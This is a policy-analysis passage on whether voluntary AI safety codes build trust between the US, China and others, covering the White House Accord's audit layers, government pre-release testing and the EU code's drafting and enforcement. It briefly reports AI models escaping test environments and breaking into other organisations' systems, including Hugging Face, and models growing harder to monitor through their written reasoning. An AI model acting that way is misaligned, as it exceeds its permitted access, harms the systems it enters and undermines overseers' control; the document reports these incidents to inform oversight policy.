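A government can open a hotline to a country that it doesn't trust at all. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, soon after they had come close to nuclear war. In this section, trust counts only if it changes what a government or company does. Three kinds of change would be good evidence of trust, but each can be confused with something similar that is not.

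| Sign of trust | What would count | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocal disclosure** | A developer publishes test results, a foreign rival answers with comparable ones, and both continue | Each company publishes only what its own government or customers require |
| **Acceptance of foreign test results** | A government relies on tests done abroad and doesn't repeat them | Evaluators in both countries use the same test |
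| **Policy eased in response** | A government relaxes a restriction and cites a foreign developer's safe conduct | A government relaxes a restriction as part of a trade deal |

The Seoul commitments came closest to producing reciprocal disclosure, because American and Chinese companies agreed to publish the same kind of document by the same date. The Chinese signatories didn't produce theirs. There is no known case of an American and a Chinese developer each releasing safety results because the other had done so.

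Governments have made more progress on foreign test results, but mainly among friendly countries. The World Internet Conference report describes an international network of government AI testing bodies that has run joint tests and, in February 2026, published areas of agreement on automated evaluations. The network's founding members included the United States and the United Kingdom but not China.

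The report also assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements in a category that combined mutual recognition of certificates, dispute settlement and cross-border enforcement. The report recommends that countries start with shared methods and joint tests, and only gradually explore whether they could accept each other's results.

The United States and China appear to have no such arrangement, although the Shanghai framework's use of American tests would make one easier to set up. If both countries use the same biology test, an American expert can understand a Chinese score but still has to trust that the company ran the test honestly and on the right model.

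Open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly avoid this problem. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American officials can test them without trusting the developer. Chinese officials can't do the same with the strongest American models, whose developers keep the weights private, so they depend more on the company's word. But downloading a model doesn't reveal what its developer does before release or what unreleased models the developer has. Either government would benefit most from believable promises about those two things.

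Neither the United States nor China has publicly relaxed a restriction and cited a developer's compliance with a voluntary code as the reason. Udinmwen reports that the United States was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies even as the two countries' leaders agreed on human control of military AI.

Codes may still have done some good. Distrust might have grown faster without them, or a published framework might have reassured an official who never said so. To find out, researchers would need to know what officials believed about foreign developers before and after seeing evidence of compliance. None of the three Chinese signatories at Seoul has published a framework, so American officials have had little such evidence to react to.

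## How can outsiders check whether a code is kept?

To check what a company does in private, outsiders usually need help from someone with access, such as an auditor, a government tester or an employee.

| | Who sees the evidence | Who pays | What the public may learn | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company report** | The company's own staff | The company | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Customers, investors and officials who read it |
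| **Hired auditor** | The auditor, as far as the company allows | The company | Often nothing, unless the code or contract requires publication | The company's managers and board |
| **Government testing** | Officials and the experts they employ | Mainly taxpayers | Often a summary at most | The government, which can ask for changes or a delay |
| **Outside scrutiny** | Researchers and journalists see what is public or leaked; whistleblowers see inside | Universities, donors and readers; whistleblowers may lose their jobs | Anything the outsiders can lawfully publish | Legislators, courts, customers and investors |

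The people who have seen the most evidence are generally the least free to discuss it. An auditor who has spent a month inside a company may have signed a confidentiality agreement. A professor who hasn't signed one can speak freely but may have seen only the public version of the model.

### Company reports

The most organised set of company reports comes from the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, launched it in February 2025 and publishes the answers online. The questionnaire has seven parts, which cover how an organisation:

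1. identifies and evaluates risks
2. manages those risks and keeps its systems secure
3. informs the public about its systems
4. governs itself and handles incidents
5. marks AI-generated content
6. researches safety and harm to society
7. uses AI for wider human benefit.

Companies answer most of the questions by describing their practices, such as how they classify risks, how they test a system before release, and whether they use independent experts. A company can answer these questions properly without giving any test results or naming a model it delayed.

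The OECD publishes the answers organisations submit without certifying that they are true. The first 20 submissions appeared in April 2025, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. In an analysis later that year, the OECD found that organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to find and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help with the testing. Large technology companies were often ahead of other organisations. But the analysis relied on what the organisations had written about themselves, so it is better evidence of what they consider good practice than of what they do.

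Participation has grown slowly. The count had reached only 25 by May 2026, although taking part costs little more than staff time.

Even an unchecked report can be useful, because it gives outsiders a specific claim to check. If a company writes that outside experts test every major model, a journalist who finds one that no outsider tested can report that the claim is false, rather than only criticize the lack of outside testing.

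Companies also sometimes publish facts that embarrass them. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

A company's account of its motives is harder to judge. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Outsiders could see that the rollout had stopped, but they had to take OpenAI's word for the reason, and a company with a disappointing product might also cite safety.

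### What the White House Accord asks for

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which came together within about a week, is the most prominent attempt to add hired auditors to a voluntary code. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, helped gather support for it.

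President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies build their own models and host other developers' models on their cloud services.

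The Accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording, including the four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
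2. **An internal review team.** A team within the company makes sure that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **An independent board committee.** Some of the company's directors receive reports from all these people and make sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

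According to the text, companies "should implement" the layers, though some news reports described them as mandatory. In a later, firmer sentence, the signatories declare that they are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense.

The Accord improves on the 2023 White House commitments in two ways. Its controls cover not only public releases but also training, when a model may already be able to break into other systems. It also calls for companies to fix the problems they find. Rugaber and colleagues point out, though, that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to.

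The biggest gap is in disclosure. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the text doesn't require the company to publish the findings or even the auditor's name. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but the public couldn't read the auditor's reports unless the company chose to publish them.

The auditor's task is also narrow. Suppose the imaginary developer Aldgate designs a control that alerts managers when a model shows dangerous hacking skills. Its model Heron, which can help a novice break into a hospital's network, sets off the alert. The managers read it and release Heron anyway. The auditor could truthfully report that the control operated as intended, because its only purpose was to send an alert.

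A stricter auditor might call Heron's hacking ability an "issue" that Aldgate has to fix, but the Accord doesn't define "issue", set a limit on risk, or require a company to withhold a model. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty, because an auditor might check only whether Aldgate followed its procedures, while an evaluator might only test Heron.

### The deadlines

The September text contained no dates. On the day of the signing, according to The Straits Times, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. The administration later set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then published the dates they had agreed on. Stan lists them:

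- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

Journalists can check whether a company has publicly announced its plan, but they may have to rely on the companies or the White House to confirm the other steps.

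The steps come in an awkward order. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls being audited. This could work well if the auditors use the month to criticise weak drafts, but it also lets a company agree on the scope and price of an audit before anyone knows what standards the company must meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The December White House statement may also have changed the auditor's job. As quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it calls for companies to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds like continuing work on the models, whereas the September text calls only for assessments of the controls. The contracts will show which version the companies have accepted, but the companies don't have to publish them.

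### The case for hired auditors

Defenders of the Accord can point to its speed. The companies went from a first conversation to a signed text in days, and had dates for the main steps about nine weeks later. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and it came into force in August 2024, enough time for a developer to release several generations of models.

A second argument is that few people outside the companies know how to monitor a frontier model during training, so a regulator that wrote detailed rules today might require the wrong tests. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including new ways to make models safer. On the day of the signing, the vice president argued more broadly for working with AI companies instead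 of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The Accord also makes particular people responsible. In a post that Basu quotes, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord's board committee best fits this description. A chief executive can ignore a worried engineer more easily than a written warning from an outside auditor to the directors. If something later goes wrong, the directors can't easily claim that nobody told them.

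Even secret audits are likely to have some benefit. A company may fix its controls because it knows an examiner is coming, which makes hospitals safer whether or not anyone publishes a report. But secret audits can do little for trust abroad, because foreign officials can't tell whether an audit was rigorous or a formality.

### Who audits the auditors?

The standard objection to outside audits is that companies choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and one known for being strict may never be hired at all.

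Two people who work in auditing have raised concerns about oversight of auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules for the profession, partly because careless auditors can otherwise undercut careful ones. Auditors would then be in a race to cut corners, like the one they are supposed to stop among AI companies.

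Both stand to gain from rules on who may audit. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and such rules would probably bring business to established firms. But they could also profit from the Accord as it stands, so their view that it needs rules still counts against it.

An audit can be useful even if the audited company pays for it. Public companies in the United States pay their own auditors, but those auditors must be licensed, apply published accounting standards, and give an opinion that investors can read. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors. The Accord copies financial auditing's internal controls, internal review, outside auditor and board committee, but not the rules that make the outside auditor's opinion trustworthy.

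Choice combined with secrecy does more damage than payment. In the earlier example, an audit that passed 90% of careful firms and 30% of careless ones raised the probability that a firm was careful from 40% to 67%. Now suppose each firm can try up to three auditors, who make their mistakes independently, and reveal only a pass:

- A careless firm fails all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so it gets at least one pass about 66% of the time.
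- A careful firm gets at least one pass 99.9% of the time.
- A firm that announces a pass is therefore careful with a probability of only about 50%.

The auditors in this example are as honest and competent as before, but an announced pass has lost most of its value as evidence because the public never hears about the failures. Requiring companies to name an auditor before the work begins, and to publish the verdict whatever it is, would restore the 67%.

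Some critics think no arrangement of this kind is enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" when models had already hacked outside systems. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. An auditor can't do much about the race, because directors who believe a month's delay will lose them the market may release a model despite a critical report.

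### Government testing before release

Government testers don't depend on the company for their fees, and they may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that private auditors aren't allowed to know. In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that set up voluntary government testing of "covered frontier models" before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this as a return to earlier policy, since Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 17 months earlier.

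Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their own safety tests, but the 2026 order lets companies decide whether to take part in testing. The administration had finished the details by early August and reportedly agreed on them with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Testing can take place up to 30 days before a public release.

Suppose Aldgate submits Heron 30 days before its launch. Government experts might find that Heron's attacks also work against power stations, which Aldgate's staff hadn't thought to test. They could warn the power companies and ask Aldgate to delay the launch. Aldgate could refuse, since the review is voluntary, but the government may also be its customer and its regulator. OpenAI's reported limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that such requests can have an effect.

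A 30-day testing window does nothing about a model that escapes control during training or that the company uses only internally. It also gives testers little time to investigate anything unexpected they find in the third week, and the company may keep changing the model while they work.

In September 2026 a coalition wrote a letter asking for the framework behind the review to be made public. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell which models the review covers, what the testers look for, or what is supposed to happen if they find something serious. If a company releases a powerful model without a review, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken a promise, because the model may not have been covered.

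Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the rules. Publishing the government's questions about pathogens might help someone who wanted to use pathogens, and companies could train their models to pass. Publishing the threshold for a covered model would carry much less risk, as would publishing a list of the models reviewed, with the dates and whether the government had asked for changes.

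Foreign governments have a further problem, which publication would only partly solve. American testers work for a government that wants to protect Americans and may want to use the model itself. They might find that Heron can break into foreign military networks and regard this as useful. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, foreign officials may also doubt that the US government always wants AI companies to be more careful.

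### Researchers, journalists and whistleblowers

The main advantage of independent researchers is that they don't need a company's invitation. They can compare its documents with its promises, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments of 2023, or test its models as ordinary users. But the documents may leave out important failures, and ordinary users can't see unreleased models.

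Journalists can sometimes uncover more. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the companies signed the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had already disclosed that there were incidents, but the report added what managers knew beforehand, which a company is likely to leave out of its own account.

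Such scrutiny can also come late. In that example, the warnings became public only after the damage, and only because someone was able to tell reporters about them. A foreign government that relied on the press would learn most about companies whose employees talk to reporters and which reporters actively investigate. It couldn't assume that a company absent from the news was careful, because the company might just be discreet.

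Whistleblowers have access that researchers lack, but the law may not protect them if they report a breach of a voluntary code. Whistleblower laws often focus on illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise may not be illegal. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned that ordinary protections were inadequate because many of the risks that concerned them weren't yet regulated. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who sees that a test was skipped may be less well protected.

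A code could help by promising that staff may report a breach to the external auditor or the board committee without going through their managers. The Accord provides for people who could receive such reports, but it doesn't mention employees who want to make them.

### When would an audit persuade a foreign government?

An audit has to meet four conditions before a foreign government can learn much from it.

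Auditors must be independent enough to give a bad verdict without losing future work. Companies could pay into a shared fund and let a neutral body assign each of them an auditor for a fixed number of years. To persuade officials abroad, the auditor must also be independent of the company's own government. The Accord does badly on independence because companies choose their own auditors and the head of American intelligence chairs the task force that follows their progress, which is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

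Auditors need access to the model that the company actually uses, including versions without the public version's safeguards, and to records and staff. They also need enough time to test repeatedly. Suppose one of Aldgate's controls fails in 1% of cases. An auditor who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and one who tries it 500 times has a 99% chance. Even then, the results are reliable only if the model behaves in tests as it does in normal use, and they may not apply once the model changes. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

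An audit needs a stated standard so that readers know what the company passed. If the six signatories of the Accord each write their own minimum standards, passing an audit will mean something different for each company, and the one with the weakest standards will pass most easily. Companies can use different controls, but they need to publish the requirement before the audit begins, in terms precise enough that two competent auditors would usually reach the same verdict. For example, "the control operates as intended" is too vague, but a company could require that the control detect at least 95% of attempts to leave the test environment.

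An auditor must be free to publish its findings even if the company dislikes them, and to correct the company if it misrepresents them. Some details should stay private, such as an unfixed weakness or the exact steps of an attack. A short public report could still give the model and version, the standard, the dates of the work, what the auditor wasn't allowed to see, and how many failures remain. Suppose an official in another country reads that Aldgate's model Heron failed two of 40 tests in March, that Aldgate fixed one of the faults by May, and that the auditor never saw the training records. The official could then ask Aldgate about the remaining fault and the missing records.

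## Who writes the codes, and who can change them?

A code that nobody can change goes out of date as models improve. A code written in 2024 might, for example, have relied on developers to catch dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. That would have been weaker protection by late 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

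If signatories can rewrite a code whenever they like, its promises give foreign officials little assurance. Under such a code, Aldgate could promise to hold back models like Heron, delete the promise on Monday, and release Heron on Tuesday. People can rely on a changing code only if they hear about changes in advance and can find out the reasons for them.

### Who drafted the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the fullest example of a code that outsiders helped to write. The idea came from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted lighter rules. In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, they objected to imposing "un-tested norms" on the companies behind general-purpose models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" instead. The final Act sets out these companies' legal duties in general terms and provides for a voluntary code to fill in the details.

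The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, had until 2 May 2025, nine months after the EU AI Act came into force, to finish a code. According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the think tank CSIS, the office first leaned towards drafting behind closed doors but opened the process under public and political pressure. A consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024.

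Thirteen unpaid independent experts wrote the text and chaired four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of severe risks, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Most worked outside the EU, at universities such as Stanford, Oxford and Montréal. They had unusual power for an unelected group, because they could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. The committees that write European technical standards, by contrast, have to seek consensus.

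Participants didn't have equal access to the chairs. Companies that build general-purpose models had their own workshops with them, while other groups mostly met them at plenary sessions. MediaLaws's *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that ten preselected people could speak at each plenary session and the rest could send questions and feedback through online forms. The chairs could also meet anyone who asked. The AI Act itself distinguishes between the two groups, providing for companies to "participate" in the drafting and for others to "support" it.

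### What changed between drafts

The code went through four versions:

- **14 November 2024.** The first draft had 36 pages and set out the main measures.
- **19 December 2024.** The second had 66 pages and added indicators for judging whether a company was carrying out each commitment.
- **11 March 2025.** The third contained 18 commitments, 16 of them only for the most advanced models. It also made the assessment of several risks optional.
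- **10 July 2025.** The final version had 12 commitments in three chapters. The smaller number doesn't prove that the duties shrank by a third, because one commitment can contain several measures.

Companies' comments affected the timetable as well as the text. Kroet (2025) reported in February that the chairs had won at least an extra month to incorporate feedback from industry.

The third draft caused the biggest dispute. A joint letter from civil society groups, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), objected that the draft had moved child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and risks to fundamental rights into a voluntary appendix. Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission's vice-president for technology, in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of their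 deal. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) added that the draft made assessing privacy risks optional and left out environmental risks, although an international scientific report had recently counted both as systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

Others disliked the same draft for different reasons. Music Business Worldwide's *European Union’s latest draft AI Code of Practice renders copyright ‘meaningless’* reports that authors, performers and record companies thought it made copyright protection "meaningless". Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations of digital companies called it an encouraging step but said it still required too much reporting. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the US government had also written to the Commission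 objecting to the code.

Drafting then paused while the companies had further consultations, and the final version came out more than two months late. The human rights group WITNESS, which had criticised the third draft, found the final version more balanced than earlier drafts. But in WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, its policy manager was still concerned that the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of requests for stronger protection of rights. When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still named threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that the law requires providers of the most advanced models to address.

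### Who signed, and what a signature does

The final code has three chapters. Any company with a general-purpose model can use the Transparency and Copyright chapters, and the Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting the model. The Safety and Security chapter matters mainly to the few companies whose models pose systemic risks. The law defines these categories, so a signatory can't escape the safety duties by choosing its own definition of a frontier model.

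Twenty-six companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, signed at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show that it meets the law on transparency and copyright in some other way.

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories plus xAI. A few small companies from the original list were gone, but the large developers remained. No major Chinese developer was listed.

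Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code could have this effect only after the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, found it adequate, which they did on 1 August 2025. Following the code still doesn't prove compliance, and the Commission can judge each signatory case by case. By contrast, a company that follows an official European technical standard is legally presumed to comply.

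The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that companies that don't sign the code compare their own measures with it and explain how those measures satisfy the law. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. So the code can still be a standard for judging Meta's safety practices, even though Meta refused to sign it. For a foreign official, this is an advantage over the Seoul commitments, which set no expectations for companies that haven't joined them.

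### The position in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes that year as time for companies to work with the Office on meeting the standards. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (SCL, 2025).

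The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, changed other dates but not these. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

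Enforcement for general-purpose models started on schedule on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the Office expects companies to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

The amendments also changed the code's legal position. The original Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The meaning of this was unclear, but on one reading it would have made the code the only acceptable way to comply, even for companies that had refused to sign. The new paragraph in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) omits this power and makes the Commission responsible for judging whether a code is adequate, with advice from the AI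 Board. The Commission can still write common rules itself if it finds a code inadequate, which gives companies a reason not to block improvements.

### How the EU code can change

The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years. If that period began when the code was published, the first review is due by July 2027. The Office may act sooner if technology or risks change, and may propose a faster procedure for updates.

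A new text doesn't automatically bind anyone. The Commission promises to share it with the signatories, who can decide whether to sign it and can withdraw from the code at any time. Suppose the EU adds a stricter test for hacking abilities in 2027, and Aldgate stays with the 2025 version. The Commission hasn't explained in its FAQ whether Aldgate could keep using the old text to show that it complies. If it could, two versions would be in use at once, and a signature would mean less unless people knew which version the company had signed.

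The Commission can also clarify what the code means without changing its text. Commitment 8, for example, requires companies to decide who is responsible for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring them, and checking that all this works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study published in October, interprets this commitment and gives companies a detailed checklist. Signatories may find that the regulator expects more specific measures than they thought they had promised.

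Some of this interpretation happens in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. Its fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The signatories have questions to raise about carrying out the code, but the meetings also give them a regular chance to argue for less demanding interpretations.

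Civil society has a different channel in the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which met for the second time in November 2026. The Forum elected one chairwoman for commercial interests and another, from CDT's European office, for non-commercial ones. Uuk reports that members discussed advising on AI agents. The Forum can advise on the Act, but it doesn't control the code's text.

### How the Hiroshima Process changes

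The G7's Hiroshima code had a much simpler origin. Governments agreed on it within about five months of launching the process in May 2023. They promised to review it as necessary, in consultation with others, but so far only the reporting questionnaire has changed.

In March 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from companies, academics and civil society groups in G7 countries, and tested it between July and September. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists participants from ten countries, five of them outside the G7 (Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland). No developing country took part. The 20 organisations included AI developers, start-ups, universities and auditing firms.

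After the pilot, the OECD planned to shorten the text where it duplicated other questionnaires and to build an easier online form. The launch followed in 2025, and that December G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after another pilot with organisations from seven countries. OECD (2026) describes three main simplifications:

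1. The form is simpler and more structured, especially for small and medium-sized firms.
2. Companies that build models, build applications or use AI answer the questions most relevant to their role.
3. Companies can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue when they describe their methods.

In the new version, the OECD simplified the form but also added material on AI agents. The announcement doesn't list deleted questions or compare the length of the two versions, so it's unclear whether developers of advanced models now have to give less detail. Dropping questions about training would lose useful information from OpenAI but not from a transport company. OpenAI and Microsoft reported under the first version and have pledged to report under the second, so researchers will be able to compare their answers.

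More than 50 organisations had made this pledge by the end of May 2026, twice as many as had published reports under the first version. They included the operator of the Paris metro, a preparatory school, and many small French firms. Amazon, Cohere and Mistral were on the list, but Anthropic and Google, which had filed reports in 2025, were not. Wider participation may spread good habits, but a foreign government can't learn whether the next frontier model is safe from the reports of firms that only use AI.

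The pilot may also have favoured the people who fill in the questionnaire over those who read it. A company can easily tell the OECD which questions take too long to answer, but the OECD may not have consulted the foreign officials who needed those answers.

### Comparing the two procedures

| | EU code | Hiroshima code and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may propose a change?** | The AI Office reviews the code and starts formal updates; others can lobby for them | G7 governments for the code; the OECD, working for the G7, for the questionnaire |
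| **Whom must they consult?** | The AI Board, on whether the code is adequate; companies and civil society may take part | Nobody in particular, though the G7 promises consultation |
| **Do they publish reasons?** | Partly: the Commission publishes its assessment of the code, but the chairs must keep details of the drafting confidential until July 2030 | Partly: the OECD summarised its changes to the questionnaire, but governments negotiated the code in private |
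| **Must signatories accept a new version?** | No, they may sign it or not, and may withdraw | No, companies don't sign the code and may choose whether to report |
| **Do other affected countries have a voice?** | Some foreign experts and observers took part, without a vote | A "Friends Group" of 66 countries and regions supports the process, but the G7 controls the text |

Both procedures are more open than the one in the White House Accord, under which six companies meet to update their own standards. But neither gives a formal say to most of the countries where a dangerous model could do harm. Civil society groups needed a presence in the EU to join its drafting process, so a digital rights group that worked only in Kenya couldn't take part. Foreign academics were allowed to join, which helps explain how people from Stanford and Montréal wrote European policy.

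Countries can also influence a code without belonging to the group that writes it. The United States had no vote on the EU code, but the Commission would have found it hard to ignore a letter from the government of the country where most leading developers are based. Kenya's government has less to bargain with. For Kenya to trust a code that others wrote, the writers need to explain their choices well enough for Kenyan experts to judge them.

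### Did companies capture the EU code?

Industry capture occurs when companies gain control of the rules that should restrain them. In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused technology companies of this after interviewing participants and studying lobbying papers. They said the companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and weakened the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two groups said the Commission hadn't responded to their complaint about conflicts of interest, so in June they took it to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions.

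That month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. A later legal study, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), also concludes that industry significantly shaped the code. It notes that lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left its rules vague. The drafters therefore had to settle questions that a parliament would normally decide, which made access to the drafters more valuable.

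Companies have a good argument for helping to write the codes. *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, argued that companies should have a bigger role because they have to carry out the code and know how the technology works. It also raised the concern that the chairs were too academic. A professor with no experience protecting model weights from theft could easily demand an impossible safeguard or overlook a cheap one.

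The outcome doesn't look like complete capture, since Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only one chapter. But complaints from both sides don't show that the code is balanced, because a company can get most of what it wants and still ask for more. Within about three weeks of publication, 26 companies had signed and the Commission and the AI Board had approved the text, so the drafters had probably made sure beforehand that it contained nothing these parties would reject.

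How much influence companies should have depends on the question. They know better than most people how long a safety test takes or which staff need access to a model's weights, but they have no special insight into whether privacy deserves as much protection as cybersecurity. If the third draft made it optional to consider risks to rights because companies lobbied for that change, their technical expertise doesn't justify it.

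Another possible explanation is the drafters' reading of the law. CDT's analysis shows that they interpreted the Act as covering only risks that come strictly from a model's most powerful capabilities. CDT thought this was a mistake, but a lawyer could reach the same interpretation without any lobbying.

The chairs' promise of confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right. At the next review, the AI Office could publish companies' submissions, with trade secrets removed, and give a reason for each major change. If Aldgate claimed that a proposed test would take six months, a university laboratory could then check that estimate.

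## What happens to a company that breaks its word?

Most voluntary codes contain no penalty for a breach. The consequences come from people who find out about it, or from laws that apply whether or not the company signed the code. The table lists these consequences from weakest to strongest.

| Consequence | Who can start it | What they must show | Used against an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
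| **Bad publicity** | Anyone | Enough to convince readers | Often |
| **Loss of customers or staff** | Any customer or employee | Nothing | Staff have resigned; there is less evidence about customers |
| **Expulsion from an industry body** | The other members | Whatever the body's rules require | No known case |
| **Deception claim** | Mainly state attorneys general and federal regulators; sometimes private citizens | The company misled the public | Yes, in several lawsuits since June 2026 |
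| **Penalty under California's SB 53** | Only California's attorney general | The company broke its own safety framework or another duty in the law | No known case |

### Publicity, customers and colleagues

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) describes a public dashboard where the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and what it considers violations. Bad publicity can push a company to act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late August OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had asked California to toughen a law it once opposed. Fear of lawsuits may have mattered as much as the publicity.

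Employees can resign in protest. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had come second to products. Customers who left a developer because it broke a safety promise are harder to find. In the best-documented dispute between a developer and a customer over safety restrictions, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because the company kept its restrictions on Claude.

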